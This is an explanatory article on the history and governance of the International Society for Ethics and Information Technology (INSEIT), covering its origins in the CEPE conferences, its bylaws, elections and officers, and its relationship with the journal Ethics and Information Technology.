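# The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT): founding, structure and governance

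## What is INSEIT, and how was it founded?

The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT, pronounced "insight") is a small scholarly society for people who study the ethics of computing and information technology. It grew out of Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE), a conference series that began in 1997 and that the society now organises about every two years. Attendees at the 2000 CEPE meeting voted to create the society, and its first elected board took office on 1 January 2001. INSEIT describes itself as a non-profit, unincorporated association, exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the United States tax code, which covers charitable and educational bodies. One of its two postal addresses is at the Ionian University in Corfu, where a research team called Information: History, Regulation and Culture (IHRC) gives the society institutional support.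 The other is the office of its President, Keith Miller, at the University of Missouri–St. Louis.

### Computer ethics in the late 1990s

Computer ethics is the study of moral questions about the design, use and social effects of computers. An early entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places it within applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical problems, and includes banking, work, medical care, national defence, family life and democracy in its scope.

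Scholars disagree about when computer ethics began. Terrell Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, traced it to Norbert Wiener, the MIT professor whose wartime work on an anti-aircraft cannon led to cybernetics, the science of information feedback systems. Deborah Johnson, the philosopher who became INSEIT's first President, put the start much later. In her foreword to Himma and Tavani's *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* (2008), she dated the scholarly field to the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the first work by philosophers to the 1980s. Her textbook, *Computer Ethics*, came out in 1985, as did a special issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy* that Bynum put together to bring the early papers to other philosophers. Johnson's dating is more useful for the history of INSEIT because the society came from her generation.

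That generation argued mainly about whether computers raise new moral problems or old ones in a new form. Johnson leaned towards the second view, writing in 1985 that computers "pose new versions of standard moral problems and moral dilemmas". She thought that existing moral theories, utilitarian and Kantian, were enough to deal with them. The textbook chapter *What Is Computer Ethics?* contrasts her with Walter Maner, who held that some of the problems were wholly new. Johnson returned to the question at the end of the 1990s in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, where she asked what it is about computers, "as opposed to bicycles or toasters or light bulbs", that leaves people unsure of right and wrong.

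In 1985, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, gave an influential explanation of why computer ethics is needed. He argued that computers spread into almost every human activity because they are malleable. They let people do things that nobody could do before, and often no law, custom or professional rule yet covers these new acts. Moor called such a gap a "policy vacuum" and said computer ethics should work out what should fill it. In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) still treated this as the classic account of why the field exists and started their review from it.

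Much of what the field studied is visible in the first editorial of *Ethics and Information Technology*, the peer-reviewed journal that the publisher Kluwer launched in 1999 and Springer now publishes. Its four editors were Jeroen van den Hoven, Lucas Introna, Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum, and Tripathi (2000), in *14.0541 ethics & IT; children teaching IT*, passed their text on to an email list for humanities scholars. The editors described two extremes. Some people held that ethics is about human beings, so that technology is beside the point; others held that information technology had changed the world so much that its moral issues were unique. The editors took no side. They did list the topics they wanted papers on, among them:

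- privacy, surveillance and cryptology
- intellectual property in new media
- patient records and "virtual medicine"
- monitoring and deskilling at work
- crime, inequality and access in the information society
- the values that designers build into systems
- artificial intelligence, virtual reality and robotics.

In that issue, Philip Brey argued that virtual reality lets users do things they would condemn in the real world, and that designers are morally responsible for how their systems present such acts. Kathleen Wallace defended anonymity but granted that it always carries some risk and makes it harder to hold people accountable. Bernard Gert applied his theory of "common morality" to copying software for a friend. The theory does not always give one best answer, but it identifies what is morally unacceptable. Moor used it to develop a method for judging new policies by their consequences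 within limits of justice. Luciano Floridi proposed a theory he called information ethics, a term that is now broader and overlaps with computer ethics. He held that every item of information has some worth of its own, and that people should judge conduct by what it adds to the whole informational environment.

According to INSEIT's *Executive Board* page, Johnson, Moor and Brey all later served as President of the society, as did Herman Tavani, who compiled the issue's bibliography.

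### A society for normative questions

Article 1 of the *Bylaws of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology* commits INSEIT to promoting scholarship, education, discussion and debate on "the ethical issues in and surrounding information technology". It names five areas: the design and development of the technology, its use and deployment, its distribution, its impacts and implications, and the social and political institutions that arise around it.

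This is a broad remit. A society concerned only with programmers' conduct could have covered only the first area or the first two. Distribution raises the question of who gets access to the technology. The last area includes laws, markets and forms of government, which no single engineer controls.

The same article of the bylaws narrows the remit by describing the society as "distinctively devoted to normative issues". Normative questions are about what people ought to do, or what would be good or just, while descriptive questions are about what is in fact the case. For example, a sociologist can use a survey to find out how many employers read their staff's email, but no survey can settle whether this is permissible, though a good answer may well depend on the facts. INSEIT's home page has "distinctly" instead of "distinctively", probably because of a copying error. The bylaws' wording is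 stronger because it means that the concern with normative issues sets the society apart.

The journal's 1999 editorial most clearly shows why such a body was wanted, although it argues for a journal rather than a society. Its four editors wrote that plenty of journals already dealt with information technology, but none explicitly addressed its ethical and value dimensions. They also thought that moral philosophy had much to contribute to the development of the technology and had not had an adequate hearing. Two of the four, van den Hoven and Johnson, had proposed the society only a few months earlier, and the commitment in the bylaws addresses the same complaint. The editors wanted lawyers, engineers and social scientists to write for the journal as well as philosophers, and the bylaws open membership to anyone interested in the subject.

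### From Dartmouth to London and back

INSEIT's origins go back to The Tangled Web: Ethical Dilemmas of the Internet, a conference that Moor chaired at Dartmouth in the summer of 1998. Some of the dilemmas were practical. In notes that survive as Dartmouth College's *Technological Implications for Privacy on the Web* (1998), one contributor listed websites where anyone could look up personal information about other people, and reported paying one of them $8 for a credit report.

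During the conference, the journal's planners met a representative of Kluwer and settled their plans. According to INSEIT's *History*, they also discussed an organisation that would "loosely tie in" with the journal and with future CEPE conferences. The conference series and the journal were already under way, and at this stage the society was meant only to give the people involved in them a standing connection.

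INSEIT's account dates the journal meeting to the summer of 1998, but its next paragraph refers to "that meeting in 1999". The first date is right. The notes from Dartmouth independently place The Tangled Web in the summer of 1998. The founders also made their formal proposal in December 1998, so they can hardly have first raised the idea the following year. By 16 June 1999, Nissenbaum was already circulating the first issue's editorial by email, which leaves no room for a planning meeting that summer. Whoever wrote the account was probably thinking of the year of the first issue.

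Van den Hoven, Johnson and what INSEIT calls "a few others" proposed the new organisation at CEPE '98, held at the London School of Economics. They planned to draft a charter and agree on an official name at the next conference, in 2000. Van den Hoven, a Dutch philosopher who works on moral method in the ethics of information technology, had founded both the CEPE series and the journal. Johnson held a post at the Georgia Institute of Technology and had written the field's best-known textbook, whose third edition was still to come.

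Among the founding papers on its history page, INSEIT lists a "call for the new association to all members" by Johnson, dated 1/25/2000. The association had no members then, since the vote to create it was almost six months away. Johnson may have written to prospective members to gather support before the conference, which fits the plan made in London. Or the date may be a mistake for January 2001, when Johnson had just become President and the association did have members. The first reading is a little better because it accepts the date as written, and because someone could easily have added the word "members" when filing the document years later, but the order of events does not rule out the second.

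The founders returned to Dartmouth for CEPE 2000, where everyone present could vote on whether to form the society. The resolution passed, establishing the society and its bylaws. INSEIT's account doesn't give the vote count. The bylaws created a class of Founding Members for the people involved in setting up the society, but gave them no special privileges. INSEIT keeps a list of their names with the first "proposal to associate".

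INSEIT's pages also give different locations for CEPE 2000, where the vote took place. The history places the conference at Dartmouth in July, while the list in INSEIT's *CEPE Conferences* places it at Boston College, in Massachusetts, on 25–27 June. Dartmouth is much better supported, since citations of the conference proceedings, which Johnson, Moor and Tavani edited, give Dartmouth College and the dates 14–16 July 2000.

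The Boston entry looks like a mix-up with CEPE 2003. The publication details of one chapter, *reliability of information* (2003), confirm that Boston College published the proceedings of that later meeting. The reference list of *Consequentialist Considerations of Intellectual Property Rights in Software* also places a separate ethics and technology conference at Boston College on 27–28 June 2003, and a CEPE meeting on 25–27 June of that year would have ended the day that conference began. The compiler may have attached the 2003 dates to the 2000 entry, but this is a guess. The compiler's list does contain mistakes, since it dates CEPE 2019 to May 2017.

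In August, after the vote, Johnson, Moor and Tavani sat on a panel about the state and future of computer ethics. The programme is preserved in *CAP 2000 at Carnegie Mellon University*, from the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), a related society. In the autumn, an election committee began work, and a ballot and nomination committee sent voters guidelines and the candidates' CVs. The first board took office on 1 January 2001, with Johnson as President.

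In February, with the board's approval, Johnson appointed Richard Spinello and Tavani as co-directors to run the society's daily affairs. Spinello wrote on law and morality in cyberspace. Tavani, a philosopher at Rivier College in New Hampshire, had spent much of the 1990s compiling bibliographies of the field. He had also announced the society to the journal's readers in a five-page notice (December 2000, volume 2, issue 4, pages 251–255).

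### 2000 or 2001?

INSEIT's home page says it was created in 2000, but its history page says it was officially formed on 1 January 2001. Other sources also differ. The Society for the Philosophy of Information's *CFP* (2013), a call for papers for a joint conference in 2014, says INSEIT was "founded in 2000". *Information Societies, Ethical Enquiries* (Taddeo and Buchanan, 2015) says it was "formed in 2001", and Elizabeth Buchanan probably knew the date, since she became one of INSEIT's co-directors in 2006. Neither text is careful with details, though, since the call for papers calls INSEIT a society for ethics "in" information technology, and Taddeo and Buchanan call it an association.

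INSEIT's founding is better dated to the vote in July 2000 than to 1 January 2001, when its first elected officers began their term. An unincorporated association exists because people agree to associate under common rules, and the people at Dartmouth did that when they passed the resolution and adopted the bylaws. There is no certificate of incorporation with a later date. The autumn election also makes little sense unless the society already existed. Tavani's notice, which INSEIT files as the announcement of its formation, appeared in the journal's December 2000 issue, before the board's term began.

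## How is INSEIT governed, and who has led it?

The people who voted at Dartmouth in 2000 adopted a short set of bylaws, which INSEIT still publishes with one amendment, from 2002. Under the bylaws, a board of seven governs the society: a President, an Executive Director and five other members. (The board is called the Executive Committee in the bylaws and the Executive Board on the website.) The society's members elect everyone on the board except the Executive Director, who runs the society's daily affairs. The President appoints the Executive Director with the approval of a majority of the elected board members.

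### How the rules work

Under INSEIT's bylaws, only members may vote or hold office, and they vote by mail ballot to keep their choices confidential. The society asks members for nominations before a vote.

The 2020 election illustrates the process. INSEIT (2019) opened nominations on 28 November and closed them on 17 December. People could nominate up to three candidates, including themselves, but those who nominated themselves had to send 50 to 100 words about their background and their plans for the society. Nominees did not have to be members already, but INSEIT expected them to join if they stood, in line with the bylaws. Nominations went to Maria Bottis, the Executive Director, whereas a committee had handled them in the first election. INSEIT's announcements of the 2014, 2015, 2020 and 2025 results name only the winners and give no vote counts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the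 elections were contested.

The Executive Director coordinates the society's activities and is responsible for membership and communication. The appointment lasts five years, but the director serves "at the pleasure of the Board", so the board can end it early. Members have no direct vote on the director, who largely runs the society, and can only elect a board that will keep or replace that person.

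The board can set dues, choose conference directors and create committees without consulting the members. In INSEIT's summer 2008 newsletter, Herman Tavani, then President, reported that the board had approved a fellowship programme and a new award to be given every two years. The bylaws did not require a membership vote for either. A committee had already picked the first four fellows, and Tavani invited members to send the board more ideas.

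The society must meet at least once every two years, at a CEPE conference or another conference the board thinks suitable. The President must give members three months' notice and a preliminary agenda. In 2008, for example, Tavani planned a meeting for September at ETHICOMP, a separate conference series on the ethics of computing, because the next CEPE conference was not until the following June.

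INSEIT's bylaws set no minimum attendance for meetings. The quorum is whichever active members are present, so if eight people with paid-up dues come to a properly called meeting, they can conduct the society's business. This is practical for a society with members on several continents, who might never gather in large enough numbers to meet a fixed quorum. It also gives a lot of power to whoever can afford the trip, and the three months' notice is the main protection for everyone else.

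Absent members have more say over changes to the bylaws. The society must announce a proposed amendment at least six weeks before the vote and send every member a ballot, so nobody has to travel to take part. The amendment passes if most of the active members who vote support it, and again there is no minimum turnout.

### Four-year terms and staggered elections

The original bylaws gave elected officers three-year terms. The first officers served terms of different lengths so that their posts would come open in different years. The society then had to hold an election every year, filling about two of the six elected posts each time.

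In 2002 the members voted to lengthen terms to four years, beginning with officers elected in 2003, so that the society could hold elections every two years. The change did not extend the terms of officers already in post or those elected in 2002.

With four-year terms and a vote every two years, about half of INSEIT's six elected posts should come up each time. This happened in the mid-2010s, when two votes filled all six posts, three at a time. According to INSEIT's *Elections Results* (2014), Anthony Beavers, Michael Nagenborg and Judith Simon joined the board for 2014–2018. The following October, INSEIT (2015) announced that Philip Brey had won the presidency and that Johnny Søraker and Richard Volkman had won seats on the board. When Brey's term began in 2016, he had three colleagues who already knew the work and had about two years left to serve.

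A later INSEIT notice, from September 2014, has the heading "Executive Board INSEIT, 2014-2017". These dates probably include both the first and last calendar years, as in the society's list of presidents, which gives Brey's four years as 2016–2019. If so, the two notices describe the same four-year term.

By 2020 the staggered election schedule had largely broken down. That February, INSEIT (2020) announced a new President, Keith Miller, and four new board members: Katleen Gabriels, Tavani, Alexis Elder and Nikos Koutras. Of the elected members, only Simon stayed on. The vote filled five posts instead of the three that a staggered vote would have filled, and INSEIT did not explain why the other two were open.

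The same thing happened five years later. According to INSEIT's *Elections results of February 2025* (2025), Miller, Gabriels and Koutras won re-election, and Antonio Marturano and Pak-Hang Wong (whom INSEIT lists as "Pak Hank Wong") joined them. Members can now replace nearly all of the elected board in one vote, which staggered terms are meant to prevent. The 2025 election caused little disruption because three of the five winners already held their posts. But the bylaws bar officers from serving more than two consecutive terms, and all three are in their second. If INSEIT applies the limit, it will need a new President and at least two new board members at the next election.

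### The presidents

INSEIT has had six presidents, whose dates come from INSEIT's own list.

| Years | President | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2003 | Deborah Johnson | Philosopher who proposed the society with Jeroen van den Hoven |
| 2004–2007 | James Moor | Dartmouth philosopher who chaired the 1998 conference where the idea came up |
| 2008–2011 | Herman Tavani | Philosopher and one of the society's first two co-directors |
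| 2012–2015 | Charles Ess | Philosopher who works on digital media and on ethics across cultures |
| 2016–2019 | Philip Brey | Philosopher of technology at the University of Twente in the Netherlands |
| 2020– | Keith Miller | Computer scientist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis |

The dates follow the bylaws closely until 2020. Johnson served three years, the original term, and each of the next four presidents served four. None of the first five served a second term, although the rules allowed it. Miller is the first president to win re-election and the first who is not a philosopher by training.

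Most of the presidents had worked for the society or its conferences before taking office. Johnson and Moor were founders, Brey had helped direct the CEPE conferences of 2005 and 2007, and Miller was on the board by 2008. Some stayed involved long afterwards. Tavani returned to the board in 2020, eight years after his presidency, and in July 2024 INSEIT named him, Miller and Bottis to choose that year's fellows. In 2015, INSEIT gave Johnson its Weizenbaum Award, which the board had created under Tavani.

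### The directors

The bylaws provide for one Executive Director, but for a long time two people shared the post. The first pair, Richard Spinello and Tavani, served the five years that the bylaws allow for one appointment. Elizabeth Buchanan and Kat Henderson replaced them in 2006, during Moor's presidency. Bottis, who teaches at the Ionian University in Corfu, became co-director in January 2014. She probably took Henderson's place, since INSEIT listed her beside Buchanan that November. By February 2020 she was the only director.

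On 12 November 2021, the board voted unanimously to reappoint Bottis for what INSEIT (2021) called a "new five-years term of service". If the term began that day, it ended on 12 November 2026. She was still director in January 2026, when she signed an email about the society's newsletter as "INSEIT Director" (Bottis, 2026). By 1 December 2026, INSEIT had announced neither a renewal nor a successor, and the latest item on its *News & Events* page was a workshop notice from 12 October.

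The lack of an announcement for less than three weeks is weak evidence that anything has changed. INSEIT reported the 2021 reappointment the day after the vote, but it announced Bottis's first appointment in July 2014, six months after she started. The board may have renewed her term without publishing the decision, or she may be staying on until it decides.

By then Bottis had been director or co-director for almost thirteen years, longer than two five-year terms. The bylaws bar any officer from serving more than two consecutive terms, but this limit probably covers only the elected posts. It appears in a sentence about officers whom the members elect for three years, and the Executive Director is neither elected nor appointed for three years. A limit is also less necessary for someone the board can dismiss at any time. The bylaws are still unclear, because they count the Executive Director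 as an officer, so a literal reading would apply the limit to Bottis.

Even if the term limit does cover the director, it is unclear which of Bottis's years count. INSEIT's 2021 notice does not give the start of her previous term, and the bylaws have no rule on time served as co-director. If her first full term as sole director ended in 2021, she has now completed two, and the limit would rule out a third.

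### The board in 2008 and today

The summer 2008 newsletter lists the whole board under Tavani, which allows a comparison with the board that took office in February 2025.

| Post | 2008 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Herman Tavani | Keith Miller |
| Director | Elizabeth Buchanan and Kat Henderson | Maria Bottis |
| Members | Philip Brey, Luciano Floridi, Frances Grodzinsky, Kenneth Einar Himma, Keith Miller | Jason Branford, Katleen Gabriels, Nikos Koutras, Antonio Marturano, Pak-Hang Wong |

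Miller is the only person on both the 2008 and current boards. The 2008 board had eight members rather than seven because two shared the directorship. Six of the eight worked at American universities or colleges; Floridi was at Oxford and Brey at Twente. Today only Miller works in the United States. Bottis is in Greece, Gabriels in the Netherlands, Marturano in Italy, Branford in Germany, Koutras in Australia and Wong in Hong Kong. In 2020 INSEIT was already pointing out that its officers came from Europe, the Americas and Australia.

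The present board also includes people earlier in their careers. Branford is a postdoctoral researcher and Wong is an assistant professor, while the 2008 board included several of the best-known people in the field. Younger members may have more reason to keep the society going, but they also tend to have less secure jobs and less money for travel.

It is unclear how Branford joined the board. He holds the fifth ordinary seat, but INSEIT did not name him among the winners in 2025. His INSEIT member profile, *Branford Jason*, has an undated "Board" label. He works at the University of Hamburg, as did Simon, who held the one seat that was not up for election in 2020. The most likely explanation is that he took over from her, either in a vote that INSEIT did not publicise or by appointment. The bylaws contain no procedure for filling a seat that falls vacant.

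### Where practice departs from the bylaws

The most serious departure from the bylaws is the length of the terms that began in 2020. Under the 2002 amendment, Miller and the four members elected with him should have served until early 2024, but INSEIT did not hold its next election until February 2025. The call for nominations had given a shorter term, from 31 January 2020 to 31 January 2023. Miller's first term therefore lasted about a year longer than the bylaws allowed and two years longer than the call had stated. Whoever wrote the call may have copied the three-year term from the main text of the bylaws, which INSEIT has never updated and which only refers readers to the amendment below.

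There is no sign that a later amendment changed the rules. INSEIT's online bylaws still had only the 2002 amendment in January 2026. Its news items from June 2022 to early February 2025 mention neither an amendment nor an election, and its *News* page for the following year reports the 2025 election result but no change to the rules. Unless the members passed an amendment that INSEIT never posted, the late election breached the bylaws.

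Miller was still acting as President when he helped choose the fellows in July 2024, although his term had run out. This does not seem to have done much harm. Many societies have a rule that officers stay in post until their successors take over, and INSEIT's board probably acted as if it had one, but the bylaws contain no such rule.

Under the bylaws, each term also starts on 1 October, but INSEIT has rarely, if ever, kept to this. The first board took office on 1 January 2001. In 2015 the society announced Brey's election three weeks after the October date, and his presidency began in 2016. The 2020 terms began on 31 January, and the present board took office in February. Only the 2014 election, with results in July, would have allowed an October start. This matters little in itself, but keeping to the October date would have made it harder to let an election slip by a year.

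The bylaws make a Treasurer responsible for the budget and for an annual financial report to the members, but they do not list a Treasurer among the officers or specify who should choose one. INSEIT named no Treasurer in its board lists for 2008, 2020 or 2025, though one of the board members may do the job without the title. In 2008 members paid their dues to an outside organisation, the Philosophy Documentation Center in Virginia, rather than to the society. But the annual report is the only financial check that the bylaws give the members, so it should be clear who has to write it.

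### Legal form and the Ionian University

INSEIT is an unincorporated association, which is a cheap and simple form for a small society. But in some American states such a group has little or no legal existence apart from its members, who may have to sign contracts or hold money in their own names.

INSEIT reports that it has 501(c)(3) status. Organisations with this status pay no federal income tax on the money they raise for their work, and American donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, these organisations must not pay out their earnings to insiders or campaign for political candidates. Most have to apply to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, for the exemption, but very small charities can claim it without applying. INSEIT does not say on its home page whether it applied.

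INSEIT depends on universities for its practical needs, and its base has tended to move with its directors. In 2008, when Buchanan was co-director, the society's email address was at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, where she worked. Today its main postal address, telephone number and email address belong to the IHRC, the research team at Bottis's university in Corfu.

Besides handling the society's mail, the IHRC collaborated on the 2025 CEPE conference in Rome, and INSEIT (2026) named it as co-organiser of the next one, in Turku, Finland, in May 2027. Bottis also directs the newsletter. The board's decision about her post therefore affects more than one job, and a director from another university might have to find the society a new office and new help with its conferences.

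## How is INSEIT tied to the CEPE conferences and to the journal Ethics and Information Technology?

Jeroen van den Hoven founded the CEPE series and organised its first conference in Rotterdam in 1997. People at the third conference, in 2000, voted to create INSEIT, which now runs CEPE and chooses its hosts. INSEIT does not control *Ethics and Information Technology*, the journal that van den Hoven launched with three colleagues in 1999. The society and the journal have shared many people, but there is no sign of a formal tie between them.

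### From Rotterdam to Turku

Ionian University's *CEPE History* lists the organisers of the first eight conferences. Lucas Introna organised the second, at the London School of Economics, and James Moor the third, at Dartmouth. The computers and society group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, cooperated on one early meeting, a joint venture between the University of East London and Erasmus University Rotterdam. *CEPE History* attaches its note about this meeting to the 1998 London conference, but the note names Erasmus as the host, so it probably belongs to 1997.

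| Year | Host or place |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Rotterdam |
| 1998 | London School of Economics |
| 2000 | Dartmouth College |
| 2001 | Lancaster University |
| 2003 | Boston College |
| 2005 | University of Twente |
| 2007 | University of San Diego |
| 2009 | Ionian University, Corfu |
| 2011 | Milwaukee |
| 2013 | Lisbon |
| 2014 | Paris, with ETHICOMP |
| 2015 | Newark, Delaware, with IACAP |
| 2017 | Turin, with ETHICOMP |
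| 2019 | Old Dominion University, Norfolk, Virginia |
| 2021 | Hamburg (online), with IACAP |
| 2023 | Illinois Institute of Technology, Chicago |
| 2025 | University of Rome Tor Vergata |
| 2027 | University of Turku (planned) |

INSEIT's officers were soon organising CEPE conferences. In 2003 the society's two co-directors, Richard Spinello and Herman Tavani, ran the Boston College conference with Frances Grodzinsky. Tavani was President when he helped to organise the 2009 conference in Corfu. The other organisers included Spinello, two members of Tavani's 2008 board, and Maria Bottis, who became INSEIT's co-director in 2014. Moor and Philip Brey also organised a CEPE conference some years before they became President.

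According to INSEIT, the conferences take place about every two years and alternate between Europe and the United States. They have mostly followed this pattern since 2003, apart from the extra meeting in Paris a year after Lisbon. Turku will break the pattern as the second European host in a row.

### What INSEIT controls

Under INSEIT's bylaws, the board appoints a director or co-directors for each of the society's conferences, at least one of whom must be at the host institution. The bylaws name CEPE only once, as an occasion when the society may hold its own meeting, and do not make the series INSEIT's property. In practice, INSEIT controls the series because universities that want to host CEPE apply to the board, which picks one.

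The board approved a proposal for the 2025 conference from the University of Rome Tor Vergata, submitted by Antonio Marturano. INSEIT announced the decision on 11 January 2024, twenty months before the conference, in *CEPE 2025. 24-26 September 2025. Rome, Italy. University of Tor Vergata* (2024). The IHRC in Corfu collaborated on the conference.

The hosts did the rest of the work. The call for papers in INSEIT's *CEPE 2025* lists Marturano and Marco Innamorati, both of Tor Vergata, as co-organisers, so the conference met the rule about a director at the host institution. They asked for abstracts of 500 to 800 words, which reviewers judged without knowing the authors' names. The organisers extended the January deadline by a month and postponed final decisions from 30 June to 28 July, less than two months before the conference.

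Marturano won a seat on INSEIT's board in February 2025, thirteen months after the approval, so the board was not choosing a sitting member's university when it picked Rome. It already knew him, though, because he had co-organised the Lancaster conference in 2001. By the time the Rome conference opened, he belonged to the body that was supposed to oversee his work as its organiser. The bylaws have no rule about this. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small society, because the people willing to host a conference are often the ones willing to stand for the board.

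INSEIT calls itself the "main organizer/sponsor" of CEPE, but it is not clear how much money it contributes. The Philosophy Documentation Center's membership page, *International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT)*, has the weaker claim that the society "co-sponsors" CEPE. At the 2019 conference in Norfolk, two cybersecurity organisations were the platinum and gold sponsors, and INSEIT was listed third, with no sponsorship level. The host probably has to find most of the money.

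### Turku 2027

The next conference will take place on 26–28 May 2027. Its theme, according to the University of Turku's *CEPE 2027*, is "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence". The Rome conference was also about AI, but this emphasis is recent. The 2019 theme was risk and cybersecurity, and AI came last of eleven topics in the 2009 call for papers that INSEIT printed in its newsletter. The topics listed for Turku include algorithmic bias, deepfakes, digital sovereignty, AI in medicine, and what new scholars of technology ethics should read about earlier ones.

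The University of Turku's *Call for Papers* sets a 5,000-word limit, compared with 3,000 for Rome. Authors must submit by 31 December 2026, and those who want a journal to consider their work must send the full paper by 15 March.

Submissions for Turku go to the email address of INSEIT's director, whereas those for Rome went to a mailbox that the organisers had set up for the conference. INSEIT is therefore more directly involved in Turku, although the chair, Kai Kimppa, is from the host university. The arrangement also makes it more urgent to settle who the director is, since Bottis's latest term seems to have ended seven weeks before the deadline.

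### Joint meetings and near misses

CEPE has met twice with ETHICOMP, the other main conference series on the ethics of computing. CERNA, a French research ethics commission, hosted the first joint meeting at Les Cordeliers in Paris in June 2014, according to INSEIT's *Events*.

For the second joint conference, the two series looked for a host together. In March 2015, INSEIT invited proposals for a meeting in the spring or summer of 2017, and Turin was chosen. INSEIT announced a separate chair for each series, Brey for CEPE and Richard Volkman for ETHICOMP. The division was less strict than this suggests, because Brey was then INSEIT's President and Volkman was on his board. The venue is uncertain, because INSEIT lists the Polytechnic of Turin and ETHICOMP lists the University of Turin. The University is more likely, since Ugo Pagallo, a professor there, was on ETHICOMP's steering committee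 at the time.

INSEIT also lists two joint meetings with IACAP, the association for computing and philosophy. The first was in Newark, Delaware, on 22–25 June 2015. The second was a virtual conference on 5–9 July 2021, based in Hamburg, where INSEIT board member Judith Simon worked.

CEPE and ETHICOMP have not met jointly since Turin, but they now take place within days of each other. Universidade Autónoma de Lisboa's *ETHICOMP 2025* gives that conference's dates as 17–19 September, and CEPE opened in Rome five days after ETHICOMP closed. In 2027 CEPE comes first. It closes in Turku on 28 May, and ETHICOMP opens in Maastricht on 2 June.

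The organisers of CEPE and ETHICOMP almost certainly know of each other's conferences. Maastricht University's *ETHICOMP 2027* lists Katleen Gabriels, who is on INSEIT's board, as one of the two conference directors. According to EasyChair's *ETHICOMP 2027*, she also chairs the programme committee, whose members include Kimppa, the chair of CEPE in Turku. Gabriels chairs ETHICOMP's permanent steering committee, and Kimppa is a member of that too. He ran the 2022 ETHICOMP conference in Turku.

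The dates let someone flying in from Asia or America attend both conferences in one trip, but they are inconvenient for a European with a small travel budget. ETHICOMP requires at least one author of each accepted abstract to attend in person, and its 2025 rules barred papers submitted elsewhere, so anyone who wanted to speak at both needed two papers. CEPE may benefit a little from its later deadline. ETHICOMP stopped taking abstracts on 19 October 2026, and anyone who missed that date can still submit to CEPE in Turku until the end of the year.

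### The case for a new journal

Van den Hoven also founded the journal, with Introna, Deborah Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum as his fellow editors. Tavani edited the book reviews and planned to publish an annotated bibliography at least once in each volume.

In the editorial that Tripathi passed on, the editors pointed to the gap that existing journals had left. They also asked why information technology should have its own ethics journal when nobody had needed one for cars, microwaves, washing machines or telephones. They answered that information technology was changing moral concepts and social values themselves, such as freedom, democracy, privacy and responsibility, along with people's capacity to act responsibly.

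This reply partly conflicts with the editors' promise to stay neutral on whether computers raise new moral problems. Someone who thinks a technology is changing what privacy or responsibility means has already partly accepted that its problems are new. A sceptic could answer that the telephone changed people's idea of privacy too. The editors could still defend the journal more modestly by saying that existing journals left a gap, which is true whichever side is right.

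They also promised to publish good work whatever its discipline, school of thought or philosophical tradition. Most of this promise remains in the *Aims and scope* of Ethics and Information Technology, but the word "discipline" no longer appears. The journal now describes itself as a meeting place for moral philosophy and information technology, though it still welcomes work connected with law, public policy and the social sciences.

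### The same people

The editorial does not mention a society, although van den Hoven and Johnson had proposed one six months before Nissenbaum circulated the text. But half of the first issue's six main papers were by people who later held office in INSEIT: Brey, Moor and Luciano Floridi. (The others were by Kathleen Wallace, Bernard Gert and Hubert Dreyfus, who used Kierkegaard's criticism of the press to argue that students need teachers in the same room.)

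Springer, which took over the journal from Kluwer, lists the journal's staff and editorial board on its *Editors* page. In April 2024, the four founders were still at the top of the list, with van den Hoven as editor-in-chief. The table compares people's posts on that list with their roles in INSEIT and CEPE.

| Person | Post at the journal | Role in INSEIT | CEPE conferences organised |
|---|---|---|---|
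| Jeroen van den Hoven | Editor-in-chief | Proposed the society with Johnson | 1997 |
| Deborah Johnson | Co-editor | President, 2001–2003 | |
| Lucas Introna | Co-editor | | 1998, 2001 |
| Herman Tavani | Book review editor | Co-director, President, later board member | 2003, 2009 |
| James Moor | Editorial board | President, 2004–2007 | 2000 |
| Philip Brey | Editorial board | President, 2016–2019 | 2005, 2017 |
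| Luciano Floridi | Editorial board | Board member in 2008 | |

Four of INSEIT's six presidents are on the list, all but Charles Ess and the current President, Keith Miller. This overlap made a formal agreement less necessary in the early years. For example, when the society wanted to announce itself in December 2000, Tavani could do so in a journal where he was already an editor.

That overlap has since shrunk. Tavani was on both INSEIT's board and the journal's list until he left the board at the 2025 election. None of the seven current board members appears on the journal's 2024 list, though the journal may have added some of them since.

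### No formal tie

INSEIT's bylaws do not mention *Ethics and Information Technology*, and they give the board no say over its editors or contents. Springer's list of editors, statement of aims and home page for the journal do not mention the society either. A newcomer could still easily take the journal for INSEIT's own, because the society's full name contains the journal's title.

INSEIT does not claim to own the journal. INSEIT's history accurately describes a "close historical connection" between the society, the journal and CEPE. In INSEIT's *Resources*, the journal comes first among fourteen "journals relevant to INSEIT". The list is not alphabetical, so the first place may be a mark of respect. Being listed does not imply ownership, though, because the list also includes the technology law journals of Harvard, Yale and Berkeley, which clearly do not belong to the society.

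INSEIT's 2008 membership form listed regular membership at $60 and student membership at $25, with no journal subscription or discount, though many scholarly societies include a journal with membership. The Philosophy Documentation Center's current page for INSEIT members lists neither benefit. Kluwer may have made members some offer in the first few years, when the journal was new and needed readers, but there is no evidence that it did.

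### Where CEPE papers appear

*Ethics and Information Technology* has published some CEPE papers, but so have other journals, and papers from the 2013 conference went to *Philosophy and Technology*. This suggests that the journal is not effectively INSEIT's own, since it would then be the natural place for the best work from each CEPE meeting.

The conference host has often published the papers itself. According to Bookpoint's *8th International Computer Ethics*, the 2009 Corfu proceedings were a printed book of 57 papers, some of which were due to appear later in ethics journals. Bottis mailed copies to participants who sent her their addresses.

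The 2019 papers are in Old Dominion University's online repository as INSEIT's *Computer Ethics*, edited by Dylan Wittkower. Past or serving INSEIT officers wrote or co-wrote five of the fifteen papers. The host's library put the 2023 papers online as a journal, which is introduced in Illinois Institute of Technology's *About the Journal*. Papers in a repository are easy to find and free to read, but they usually count for less than papers in an established journal when a young academic needs a job.

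The Rome organisers tried to meet that need. They promised to place selected papers in special issues of journals and named six as examples, including the *International Review of Information Ethics* and *World Futures*. *Ethics and Information Technology* was not one of the six, and only two of the six are on INSEIT's own list of relevant journals.

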